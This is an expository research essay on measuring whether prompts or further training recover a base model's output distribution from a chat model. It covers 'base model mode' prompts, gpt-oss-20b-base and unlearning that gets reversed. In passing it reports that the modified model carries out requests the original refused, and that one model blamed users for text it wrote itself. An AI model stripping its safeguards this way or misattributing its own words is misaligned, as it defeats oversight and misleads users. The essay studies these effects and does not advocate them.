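Some outputs are too rare to find by plain sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed estimating their probabilities as a general problem, and several later papers have worked on it. Most of those papers are about safety, where a one-in-a-million output can appear daily in a service that answers a million queries a day.

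The main technique is *importance sampling*. Instead of sampling from the model $p$, the tester samples from another distribution $p^*$ that produces the rare event often, and gives each sample a weight to correct for this:

$$w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.001 under $p$ and 0.5 under $p^*$, and every sample that contains it has a weight of 0.002. In 200 draws from $p^*$ it appears about 100 times, so the estimate is about $100 \times 0.002 / 200 = 0.001$, with a standard error of about 7% of that value. Plain sampling from $p$ would need about 200,000 draws to be as precise. The gain is smaller when the weights vary.

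In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole completions from TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, partly to find out how often it writes something very hard to read. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report that for larger chat models, reweighting matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

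The technique only works if $p^*$ can produce everything of interest that $p$ can. A sampler with top-p truncation can't, so the estimate will leave out whatever the truncation removes. The tester also needs the probability of each text under both distributions.

The estimates can be badly wrong for very rare continuations. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested four methods on events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They used transformers with one, two or four layers, for which earlier researchers had found the true probabilities by running more than four billion inputs. Two methods that search for inputs that produce the event often found none and estimated its probability as zero. A third method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's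 own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one event to another.

The sizes of the errors in those experiments may not carry over to a recovery check, because the randomness there came from the prompts, while a recovery check fixes the prompt and samples the answers. But if a method wrongly estimated a probability as zero, the recovered model would appear to have lost an output it can still produce. Before using such a method, the tester should try it on base-model events whose probabilities they can calculate directly.

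*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses results from a small set of queries to forecast the worst case over a much larger set. This could help estimate how badly a recovery method might do on untested prompts, provided the tested prompts are representative.

### The base model's own tail is distorted

LeBrun and colleagues tested whether language models learn the right probabilities for rare sentences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language. They then trained other models on a million sentences of this language and compared the probabilities those models assigned to 500,000 new sentences with the true probabilities.

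The models gave the new sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. Some underestimation is unavoidable, for the same reason that any mismatch makes the average score of base samples negative, so the increase for rarer sentences is more informative. To find where the missing probability went, LeBrun and colleagues damaged sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens, up to 30 times each. The models gave the badly damaged sentences too much probability. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it.

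These were small models by current standards, and the language they learned came from another model, so the size of the error in a modern base model could be quite different. If the pattern holds, though, a base model writes rare but sensible sentences less often than people do and garbled ones more often, and a faithful recovery has to reproduce both errors.

This also affects the Good–Turing comparison. Some of the 320 base singletons may be garbled, and a method that loses only those has a different fault from one that loses real surnames. The tester should report garbled singletons and real surnames separately.

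### Guessing who wrote a comment

An informal experiment by Janus shows what a lost tail can look like. Janus gave gpt-4-base, GPT-4's base model, the text of a LessWrong forum comment followed by "- comment by", and read the probabilities of the next token. For a comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist well known on the forum, the model gave his name a probability of about 92%. For a comment by Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, it gave "Beth" 5.9%, slightly less than it gave three other names.

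When Janus used Gwern's comment instead, the probability of "Beth" was only 0.005%, so the right text raised it by a factor of about 1,100. The weaker base model davinci-002 gave "Beth" only 0.01% even for her own comment, but that was still four times the probability it gave for Gwern's. Sampling would hardly ever reveal that difference, since it takes around 30,000 draws to see a name with a probability of 0.01%.

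Chat models seem to guess famous people instead. Gwern reports that ChatGPT-4, given the same comments, suggested names such as Timnit Gebru, Sam Altman and Yann LeCun, most of whom write nothing like the real authors. He describes this as mode collapse over possible authors.

The evidence is anecdotal. It covers two comments and a few attempts, and it compares a base model's token probabilities with a chat model's list of guesses, which would favour prominent names anyway. Claude, another chat model, is a counterexample. It firmly attributed Gwern's comment to him, and its guesses for Barnes's comment were less famous researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, to whom the base model had given probabilities of only 0.27% and 0.96%. Gwern quotes a person who thought Claude's guesses might have been better than the base model's.

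A proper version of this test would use a few hundred texts by little-known authors, all published after the models' training data ends. The tester would give the base and recovered models the same text and closing words, then compare the probabilities they give to the real author, several other little-known writers and several famous ones. A recovered model that gave Christiano 20% for Barnes's comment would be a poor match, even though Christiano is a sensible guess. A chat model that is only imitating a base model might well fail this test, because it would have to reproduce small probabilities for names it rarely mentions.

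## When a chat model plays a base model

Some prompts make a chat model stop writing like an assistant. Its replies start mid-sentence, switch speaker or genre without warning, and read like fragments of web pages. The leading developers don't let the public use their newest base models, so some people treat these prompts as a substitute. The tester has to find out whether the chat model's probabilities then follow the base model's, or whether its text only resembles a base model's.

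### How the prompts work

Most of these prompts present the reply as part of a document that already exists. Some ask the chat model to act as a computer displaying a stored file. Others leave the user's message unfinished, so the model continues it instead of answering. iter.ca's *Getting chat-tuned models to act kinda like base models* describes a method that uses imaginary tools, such as one that fetches web pages. The model writes a request to the tool and, since the tool doesn't exist, makes up the web page itself.

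Another method is *prefilling*, in which the user writes the beginning of the assistant's reply and the model continues from there. If the beginning sounds very unlike an assistant, the rest often does too. Anthropic stopped allowing prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6, according to iter.ca, while Google's Gemini models still allow it.

Janus calls the result "base model mode" and defines it as a state in which models like Claude revert to behaving "qualitatively like base models". This definition covers what the text is like, but not whether continuations appear as often as they would in the base model.

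The mode has practical uses. Claude Opus 4 drafted the 2025 LessWrong post *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* from one of Janus's prompts, samples of the author's past writing, and an outline. The draft was closer to the author's style than Claude's usual drafts, though it still needed heavy editing. But a chat model can copy a style from samples without behaving like a base model, and the post doesn't compare this draft with one that Claude wrote from the same samples in its ordinary chat mode.

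### Collapse at a higher level

A commenter on that post asked whether anyone had checked that the prompt reached the base model, and not the assistant persona imitating one. In the commenter's experience, a model that seems to have changed persona is often still the assistant imitating another. Its text may be better written than the usual chatbot prose but still lack the rare continuations that make a base model valuable, which the commenter called "mode-collapse on a higher level".

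The idea is easier to see if we split the model's choice in two. A model continuing a prompt $x$ in effect settles on a kind of document $c$, such as a recipe or a forum post, and then on a text $y$ of that kind:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

If every text belongs to exactly one kind, the total entropy is the entropy of the kinds plus the average entropy within a kind. Suppose a base model writes 20 kinds of document equally often, with ten equally likely openings for each. Its entropy is $\ln 20 + \ln 10$, or 5.30 nats. A chat model playing a base model might write only eerie fragments, with 200 equally likely openings, and its entropy would be $\ln 200$, also 5.30 nats. No opening repeats often enough to look suspicious, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.95, because the base model writes eerie fragments in only 5% of runs.

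### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet outputs

The best-known examples of base model mode come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under Janus's supervision, it used a computer to write a script that called another copy of the model with a file-display prompt, then described the results in a LessWrong post. Janus vouched that the model had run the experiments.

Each prompt ended in a single word, and small changes to that word changed the output a lot. A first-person pronoun led to vulnerable introspection, a neuter pronoun to cosmic horror, and question words to a philosophical sonnet or dark questions about existence. The post also reports that some themes recurred whatever the word was, including consciousness, authenticity and recursion. One output, in capital letters, was about giving coherent answers in public while struggling with doubts in private.

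Although the variety of form suggests base-like behaviour, the themes count against it, since most web pages that contain a pronoun or a question word have nothing to do with machine consciousness. Someone asked to imagine the raw inner voice of an AI would probably produce much the same themes, as we'd expect if the Assistant were playing a part.

However, the prompt alone may explain the themes. The imaginary file named Claude as its author and had labels warning that its contents were hazardous. A real base model would also generate a plausible continuation of a dangerous file by an AI, and could draw on the many troubled machines in fiction. According to the post, putting the model's name in the file encourages self-reflection.

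If a pretending chat model wrote about machine consciousness in 60% of runs with this prompt, and a true base model did so in 50%, one output on the theme would favour pretence by only 1.2 to 1. If the file were instead an unlabelled shopping list, and the chat model's rate were still 60% but the base model's were 1%, the same output would favour pretence by 60 to 1. Nobody has reported the base model's rate for either prompt, so readers can't tell how strongly such an output favours pretence.

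The post also gives no counts. If 5% of a model's outputs are eerie, 200 runs will produce about ten, enough for a striking post. A true base model could produce ten just as easily.

### Several hundred outputs from Claude Opus 5

A larger collection appeared in the summer of 2026, when users found that unfinished messages made Claude Opus 5 continue the user's text. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the model was acting like a base model. When users asked the model why it had written something, it consistently said the users had written it, so asking it what happened doesn't help.

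*What Claude Saw Below*, an essay by a researcher who studies how chatbots reinforce delusions, draws on several hundred of these outputs. They ranged from single words to endless loops, and included a journal's rejection letter, poems, short stories and imaginary user requests. Some changed language partway through. But two themes dominated. The most common was a person losing touch with reality while talking to an AI, followed by whether Claude is conscious. Claude's pet phrases, such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely", also appeared in text supposedly written by a human.

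The prompts again explain some of this. The researcher had Claude's memory feature switched on, so each prompt came with notes about earlier conversations, many of them on AI and delusions. Some prompts also asked the model to finish a statement about itself. The pet phrases are harder to explain this way, but if Claude wrote the notes, a base model could have picked the phrases up from them.

Many of the riskiest outputs ended by switching to another speaker, who disowned the earlier text. This looks like an effect of post-training, because iter.ca reports that Claude is good at correcting itself after a bad start and suggests that Anthropic may train it to do so. A base model would presumably produce such endings less often, but confirming that would require comparing the two models' outputs.

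The essay's outputs include a story called "The Cartographer's Daughter". Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), a blog whose author sent the same model 649 messages made of punctuation, also reports a story about a cartographer, about 5,000 tokens long. Different users got these stories from different prompts. Two stories among so many outputs are weak evidence of a pattern, but cartographers are a rare enough subject that it would be worth counting how often they appear.

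### Did post-training leave this text alone?

Post-training mostly trains what the model writes in the assistant's turn. According to iter.ca, post-training doesn't optimise the model to write sensible user messages, tool results or system prompts. If so, the model's predictions for such text stay close to the base model's, and a prompt can recover outputs like the base model's just by getting the model to write that sort of text.

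Marks and colleagues report that, in their experience, chat models' completions outside a conversation look "very similar" to those of base models. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a short request for a poem without chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file. In a normal chat, Claude Opus 4.5 answered a message containing only a placeholder from a code template by continuing a Python script. The assistant's manner vanished completely in both examples, but each is a single sample and doesn't show how often the base model would write the same thing.

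The other explanation is that post-training shifts this text as well. All text passes through the same weights, so an update that improves the assistant's answers can also change the model's predictions for a web page. iter.ca reports an example of this. Claude was much more likely to invent an error message when an imaginary tool sent an uncensored model an unsafe request than when the request was ordinary. The page also reports that Claude avoids making up future news, even after accepting that the year is 2030. That is weaker evidence, because a base model has seen no news from 2030 either.

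Marks and colleagues measured such a shift. They wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks based on a coin flip, and had the model continue the message with the result. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, one of the model's favourite tasks, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. They repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks, swapping heads and tails so that any preference for heads itself would cancel out. The chat model consistently favoured the outcome it preferred, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

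If the base model splits evenly on that first message, the two models are about 0.49 apart after rescaling heads and tails to add up to 1, which is nearly the largest possible distance from an even split between two answers. This is the clearest evidence that the user's turn doesn't simply keep the base model's probabilities.

Marks and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the result, including two that don't require the Assistant to be pretending. One is *persona leakage*, in which post-training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, whoever is supposed to be speaking. The other is that the model has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.

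The evidence for the two explanations is compatible if the size of the shift depends on the subject. The Assistant's preferences have no bearing on a notebook file, but they could affect the result of a coin flip that decides whether to poison a city. The prompts should therefore include both neutral and distressing subjects, because a tester who used only recipes and football reports could find a close match and miss a large error on violent or distressing subjects.

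The position of the text matters too. In most public uses of base model mode, the chat template still opens an assistant's turn, and the model writes its imaginary file or web page there. Post-training specifically trained the model's outputs in that turn. So outputs from a file-display prompt may differ from the base model's, even if completions without any chat formatting match them exactly.

### Leaving the Assistant behind

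Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, help explain why the strange outputs are strange in similar ways. They had three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer questions both normally and as 275 characters. For each character, they averaged the model's internal activity while it wrote. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average for the model's normal answers and the average for all the characters.

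When Lu and colleagues pushed the models' activity away from the Assistant's end, Qwen often invented a human life, such as that of an economist born in São Paulo. At extreme settings, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet outputs sound much like this, although Lu and colleagues changed the models' activity instead of their prompts and didn't test Claude.

In another experiment, a second model played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The chat models stayed near the Assistant's end when discussing coding. They drifted away when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about AI self-awareness. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. A prompt that names the model and invites it to reflect on itself could therefore cause the same kind of drift without restoring the base model's probabilities.

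The axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and pushed the base models along it towards the Assistant's end. The base models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a spiritual or religious purpose. So a spiritual tone could plausibly come from moving away from the Assistant in particular. Ordinary web text, which a base model should mostly produce, isn't especially spiritual.

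A prompt that moves the chat model's activity away from the Assistant's end of the axis hasn't necessarily recovered the base model's behavior, because playing a pirate also moves it away. A low position on the axis shows only that the model isn't behaving as it usually does, which is true of both a good imitation of a base model and a real recovery.

### Predictions for each explanation

The commenter proposed checking surnames and random numbers, token probabilities on ordinary text, and the effect of adding random web excerpts to the prompt. The visible replies discussed how to set up the prompt and gave no results, and nobody seems to have published any since. The table turns these proposals into predictions and adds a check for recurring themes.

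| Test | Post-training left the text alone | The Assistant's traits leak into it | The Assistant is pretending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames and numbers | Base model's shares | Close to the base model's shares | New favourites, or too even a spread |
| Token probabilities on ordinary text | Close to the base model's | Close on neutral subjects, further away on sensitive ones | Far from the base model's, especially at the start |
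| Added web excerpts | Same effect as on the base model | Nearly the same effect | Much wider output, with subjects taken from the excerpts |
| Themes across unrelated prompts | Base model's rates | More of the Assistant's concerns where the subject allows | The same few themes nearly everywhere |

Leakage and pretence can occur together, so real results may be less tidy. For the surname test, the tester puts the sentence about the chemistry teacher at the end of the imaginary file and runs it 200 times. Suppose the chat model normally answers "Patel" in 70% of runs, and in base model mode answers "Hargrove" in 45% and 30 other names in the rest. The output is now more varied, but if the base model writes "Hargrove" in 6% of runs, the method has replaced one overused name with another, and the two models' distributions are still at least 0.39 apart.

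Numbers make a better test when they come up in passing, such as in a house number or a bus route. A direct request for a random number is a familiar test, and a model can avoid 7 just because it has learned that 7 is the obvious answer. West and Potts found that tuned models often gave 7.

### Token probabilities on ordinary text

For this test, the tester collects ordinary passages published after both models' training data ends and places each one inside the imaginary file. The tester then records the next-token probabilities throughout each passage for the chat model with this prompt, the chat model with the passage alone, and the base model with the passage alone. The prompt has helped if it brings the chat model's probabilities closer to the base model's.

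The results need to be broken down by token position. After 500 tokens of a gardening column, almost any competent model will predict more gardening, so a chat model imitating a base model could score well there. The first few tokens matter more because they determine what kind of document it will be. If the divergence averages 0.40 nats per token over the first 20 tokens and 0.05 over the next 980, the overall average is 0.057, which obscures the much larger divergence at the start.

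A good score doesn't guarantee good samples. The passages give the chat model ordinary text to predict from, but when it generates its own text, it might drift after a paragraph into a theme it overuses and stay there. For a closed model such as Claude, the developer may be the only one who can run this test, since it requires both the token probabilities and the base model.

### Adding random web excerpts

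The commenter also asked whether the output becomes more diverse when the prompt includes random excerpts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If the chat model is only imitating a narrow range of base-model text, the excerpts should widen that range. They should add much less diversity if the model already follows the base distribution.

The excerpts can also supply the variety themselves. If every call has different excerpts and the model writes something similar to the last one, the outputs will differ just as the excerpts do. So the tester should draw perhaps 20 sets of excerpts and make 20 calls with each. With $Y$ for the subject of the output and $E$ for the set of excerpts, the total entropy splits into two parts:

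$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid E) + I(Y; E)$$

$H(Y \mid E)$ is the average entropy among outputs that had the same excerpts. $I(Y; E)$, the *mutual information*, is the part of the total entropy that comes from changing the excerpts. Here are some invented results, given as effective numbers of subjects.

| Model | No excerpts | Same excerpts in every call | All sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 8 | 14 |
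| Chat model that follows the base | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| Chat model that is pretending | 2 | 3 | 12 |

The pretending model has nearly as high a pooled score as the base model, but its output is still narrow with any one set of excerpts. Changing the excerpts multiplied its variety by four, from 3 to 12, and the base model's by only 1.75. The base model has to get the same excerpts, because a run of unrelated web pages makes another unrelated page more likely, which changes the base model's output too.

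### Themes that recur across unrelated prompts

The complaint about the Claude outputs is that they return to the same subjects whatever the prompt. Testing this requires prompts unrelated to those subjects, such as a recipe, a match report, a tenancy agreement and a letter to a cousin. The imaginary file should have a neutral name and not mention AI.

The labelling could follow *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which asked 20 models for 20 essays each on any subject and had another model record the theme, tone and keywords. The models tended towards the same abstract keywords. When they also had a computer to use, common subjects included the Mandelbrot set, the Game of Life and NASA missions. The models were answering an open-ended request, not playing a base model, so these results only suggest what to look for in base model mode.

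A chat model may often write about the same subjects because of its pre-training data, so this alone doesn't prove that it is pretending to be a base model. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* collected 256,000 samples from 16 models given almost no input. OpenAI's gpt-oss models wrote about programming in 27.1% of samples and mathematics in 24.6%, DeepSeek's models often wrote religious text, and Qwen's often wrote multiple-choice questions. The tester has to compare the rate of each theme with the base model's.

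Suppose the tester draws 50 outputs for each of 40 prompts from both models, and a judge who can't see the source marks every text that touches on machine minds, confinement or dread. If the chat model has the higher rate on 35 of the 40 prompts and the base model on the other five, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because two identical models would produce a result that lopsided in the chat model's favour less than once in a million tests. The tester should count prompts, not outputs, because 50 continuations of one recipe aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence about themes.

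A fixed list of themes would miss unexpected ones such as cartographers. To find these, the tester can use half the prompts to identify words that appear under many different prompts in the chat model's outputs but under few in the base model's, then check whether the pattern holds on the other half. Without that split, a search through thousands of words will find a few that look overused just by chance.

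### Trying the prompt on an open model

All of this is possible today with an open model whose base is public, such as Olmo 3 or Llama 3.1. The tester runs the same prompts under five conditions:

- the base model with only the opening of the text
- the base model with the full imaginary file around the opening
- the chat model in its ordinary manner
- the chat model with the imaginary file
- the chat model with one plain sentence asking it to write like a base model

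With 40 openings and 50 draws each, the total is 10,000 short texts. The plain request is the imitation control, which the elaborate prompt has to outperform.

The published examples don't include a run of the base model with the imaginary file, which would show how much the file changes the text when no Assistant is involved. Suppose the chat model with the file is 0.35 from the base model with the bare opening, and adding the file moves the base model itself by 0.20. Then the file accounts for some of the distance, but the chat model must still be at least 0.15 from the base model given the same file. If the base model also fills the file with talk of consciousness, those themes can't show whether the chat model is pretending.

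A success on Olmo 3 wouldn't show that the prompt works on Claude, whose post-training is different and probably much more extensive. Marks and colleagues expect that more post-training will generally make chat models less like their base models. A failure on Olmo 3 would be slightly better evidence about Claude, since it would show that a chat model can be prompted to produce convincing base-like text without following its base model. People developed these prompts on Claude, so it might be hard to get the prompt to work on Olmo 3 at all, and the tester should first check that Olmo 3 drops its assistant manner.

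## Combining the tests into a verdict

Passing one test is weak evidence that a recovery method reproduces its base model's distribution, because the method can match the base model on surnames and still produce a different distribution of stories. But a clear difference on any test shows that the two distributions are not the same, so the tester can start with the quickest tests and stop at the first clear failure.

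### The order of work

Before running anything, the tester writes down the reference checkpoint, the controls, the largest distance they will accept and the prompts, and sets half the prompts aside for a final check.

Within each level of access, the steps in this table run from cheap to costly.

| Access | Test | Stop and reject the method if |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of both models | Exact probabilities of one-word answers | The distance from the base exceeds the tolerated distance |
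| Weights of both models | KL divergence, entropy and logit gaps on base text | The method does worse than a model with a tenth of the tuning left in |
| Base model's probabilities | Log loss of recovered samples under the base | It differs from the log loss of fresh base samples by more than the agreed margin |
| Base model's probabilities | Rank-based uniformity test | The ranks bunch together, across prompts or within one |
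| Text only | Counts of numbers, coin flips and surnames | The method gets no closer to the base than the best temperature or imitation control |
| Text only | Plot labels and recurring themes | The plots differ by more than the tolerated distance, or one theme is too common on most prompts |
| Text only | Two-sample test on longer texts | The texts are further from the base than a mixture with 10% chat texts |
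| Text only | Good–Turing estimate and coverage | The recovered model's tail is clearly smaller than the base model's |

A tester who has the weights starts with the first step and continues through the text-only steps, because a model that assigns good probabilities to existing text can still drift when it writes its own. If two sets of base samples differ by more than the tolerated distance, the tester needs more samples before moving on.

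### What the pattern of results suggests

A failed test shows that the distributions differ, and the other results help to explain why.

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, plots, log loss and tail all match, including on the prompts set aside | The outputs follow the base model | Errors too small or too rare for the tests to detect |
| High lexical diversity, low semantic diversity, the same themes on unrelated prompts | The Assistant is playing a base model | The base model has the same themes when given the same prompt |
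| High entropy, poor scores under the base model, shares closer to even | Added noise | An exaggerated imitation of strange text |
| A good match on text like the method's training data, a poor match elsewhere | A newly learned distribution | A partial recovery that has reached some subjects first |
| Common answers match but rare ones are missing | Partial recovery, or hidden truncation | Too few samples |

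### A worked example

Suppose a tester has the base model's weights but only text from the chat model. The recovery method is a long prompt that presents each story as a file on a computer. The tolerated distance is 0.10. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Test | Base against itself | Best control | Method | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word continuations, distance over 2,000 draws | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.075 | Pass |
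| Rank-based uniformity, statistic over 300 prompts | 0.17 | 4.90 | 0.21 | 0.46 | Pass |
| Story plots, distance over 1,000 stories | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.06 | Fail |

A match requires all three results to hold, so passing two of the three tests isn't enough, and the tester should find out whether the failure is real. The plot test seems to be working, because separate samples from the base model match each other and the judge mislabeled only three of the 100 stories that the tester labeled by hand.

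The shares of each plot show where the difference comes from.

| Plot | Base | Chat | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inherited house | 50% | 96% | 34% |
| A sinking ship | 30% | 3% | 20% |
| A stranger at the door | 20% | 1% | 14% |
| The narrator turns out to be a machine | 0% | 0% | 32% |

If some of the chat model's collapse remained, there would be too many house stories. But when the machine stories are excluded, the other three plots have shares of 50%, 29% and 21%, almost exactly the same as in the base model. Noise would have produced various odd plots rather than an excess of one. The method also hasn't trained the model on a new distribution, because it is only a prompt.

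The remaining explanations are that the Assistant is playing a part or that the file itself suggests machines. When the tester gives the base model the full prompt, it writes the machine plot in 1% of runs, so the file isn't the cause. On 34 of 40 unrelated prompts, such as recipes and tenancy agreements, the chat model brings up machine minds more often than the base model does. Imitation by the Assistant is now the best explanation.

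The two passed tests fit this explanation. All 320 machine stories open normally and reveal the narrator after about 100 tokens, but the rank test covered only the first 30 tokens and the other test only one word. Overall, the method matches the base model on short continuations of these prompts but doesn't recover its stories. Someone who needs surnames could use it. A diversity score would have missed the problem, because the method's effective number of plots (3.8) is higher than the base model's (2.8).

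### Too many tests, and tuning to the test

Running many tests without correction can make a good method fail. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, a perfect recovery will fail at least one of them with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test would need a p-value below 0.0025 to count as a failure.

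A bad method can also pass by luck if the developer tries enough versions. If each of 20 useless prompts has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The report should therefore include the number of versions tried, and the tester should retest the chosen one on fresh samples. Requiring a method to pass every equivalence test doesn't increase the risk of a false success, because a bad method would still need luck to pass the test it should fail.

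Tuning a method on the same measure later used to evaluate it is harder to correct. Suppose a developer searches 500 prompts for the one whose surnames come closest to the base model's. If every prompt's true distance is 0.30 and the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.03, the best one will appear to be about 0.21 away. Fresh samples would reveal that this result was luck, but they wouldn't help if the search had found a prompt that fixes surnames and nothing else. To detect this, the tester needs the prompts set aside at the start and at least one kind of measure the developer didn't use.

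A related experiment shows that a restored model can match the original much more closely on some prompts than on others. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method for restoring a chat model's safety behaviour after further training has damaged it. The researchers compared the restored and original models' losses on individual examples. The correlation was 0.996 on harmful requests but only 0.460 on a general set of instructions, so a tester who looked only at the harmful requests would have thought the original model had been recovered.

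### gpt-oss-20b-base

In August 2025, Jack Morris released gpt-oss-20b-base, which he made from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the original as a reasoning model. VentureBeat reports that Morris first tried prompting and found it ineffective. He then trained a small add-on to three of the model's layers, equal in size to 0.3% of its parameters, to predict the text of about 20,000 web documents.

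The modified model clearly behaves differently from the original. It no longer reasons step by step by default, and it carries out requests the original would refuse. Morris's model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, published under the username jxm, gives nine sample outputs. Asked for the capital of France, the model continues with more quiz questions, as a web page might. Given the first line of "Jabberwocky", it gets the next two lines right, then writes "outgimbling" where Lewis Carroll wrote "outgrabe".

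Each prompt on the card has only one output, so the samples can't show how often the model would write anything else. The card doesn't report the model's distance from any base model. Morris concedes "some error" in the recovered distribution, but neither the card nor VentureBeat's article gives its size.

Morris also found that the model could reproduce passages word for word from three of the six books he tried. This supports the idea that memorised text survives post-training, although six books are too few to estimate how much. It doesn't show that the model's probabilities match the base model's, because the next word in a memorised passage is nearly certain, and any model that remembers the passage will give that word a high probability. A test for recovery has to use contexts where several continuations are plausible, as with "laughed" and "wept".

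Models that are nothing like base models can also recite books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models, including GPT-4o, to expand plot summaries into finished prose. The models then reproduced as much as 85–90% of copyrighted books that weren't in the fine-tuning examples. This task is still a form of instruction following, so memorised text can return without the base distribution.

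Morris's model still sometimes acts like a polite chatbot when the prompt labels its speakers "Human" and "Assistant", and according to its model card, it can still work as an assistant if the user applies the chat template. The training may have stopped the model from treating every prompt as part of a chat while leaving the Assistant itself intact. But a true base model can also play an assistant when the prompt looks like a conversation, so this behaviour is weak evidence either way.

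Later benchmark scores don't help much. CodeSOTA's benchmark page, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, lists only Polish-language tasks, with an average of 48.9%, and these measure what the model can do, not how often it writes each continuation. A low log loss on web text wouldn't settle the question either, because the training directly minimised it. The claim to have recovered the distribution is therefore untested, and OpenAI may be the only organisation that can test it directly, since it never released the base model.

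### An old distribution or a new one?

Further training on web text could bring back probabilities that the chat model still stores, or it could teach the model to write like the new text. Restored probabilities should match the base model's even on untested prompts, while newly learned ones may match only where the training text resembles the base model's own output.

Both could happen at once. Morris's training used at most 1,500 × 16 × 8,192 tokens, or about 200 million. That is far too few to teach a model English and general knowledge from scratch, so what the model writes about must come largely from its earlier training. But the proportions of different kinds of document, such as code, recipes and forum posts, could come from FineWeb, the collection of web pages that Morris used. Some critics of gpt-oss think OpenAI trained it heavily on synthetic data. If they are right, the real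 base model would often write text like that data, and training on ordinary web pages would make the outputs less like the base model's.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason to expect restoration. They call a tuned model *elastic* if a simple operation with a small dataset brings it back within a fixed distance of the original. They argue that further training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset much more than what it learned from a large one. Pre-training uses far more data than post-training, so further training should move the model back towards its pre-training behaviour. In their experiments, performance fell quickly and then much more slowly, which they interpret as the model returning to that behaviour.

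This doesn't fully carry over to recovery, because the theorem treats the model as if it trained on all the data at once, whereas post-training and further training happen in sequence. Also, a curve that levels off doesn't show where the model has ended up. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports a similar curve for chat models that trained further on clinical text. Most of the change in their word frequencies came in the first 2 billion tokens. But the researchers measured that change from the original chat model, so the curve doesn't show whether the outputs moved towards the base model.

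Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small models on children's stories, some with plot twists, tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control model had seen no twists in pre-training. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and for two tuned models that began at the same level.

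| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned away from twists, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Tuned away from twists, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists relearned them faster than the control learned them, which suggests the ability was still there. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so a tester who looked only at the finished models would have missed the difference. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the samples were probably small.

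Research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, also suggests that training can hide knowledge without removing it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore the lost performance. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the removed facts and tested them on other facts that nobody could guess from the first set. The models regained 88% of their earlier accuracy. The retraining data didn't contain the answers, so the models must have kept that knowledge after unlearning.

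These studies measured whether an ability or a fact returned, not whether every continuation regained its old probability. Restoration also depends on how the model was changed. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) removed logical rules from tiny two-layer networks. When they edited the original weights, training on unrelated rules often brought the removed rule back, but it never returned when they instead trained a new network to imitate the old one without that rule. Post-training is more like editing the original weights, since it starts from the base model's weights.

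### An experiment that would tell

The obvious experiment is to repeat Morris's training on chat models whose base models are public. *Represented but misread* (2026) used several suitable pairs, including Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. These two are especially useful because their base models have very different distributions over the numbers from 1 to 30. OLMo's is nearly even and Qwen's is far from even, so the distance between them must be at least 0.41.

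The tester could run the experiment as follows:

1. Collect 20,000 web documents that contain no digits, so that the training text can't teach the models how often to write "17".
2. Train both chat models on these documents with Morris's settings, saving copies after 50, 150, 500 and 1,500 steps.
3. Give both base models the same training, to measure how far the documents move a model that has nothing to recover.
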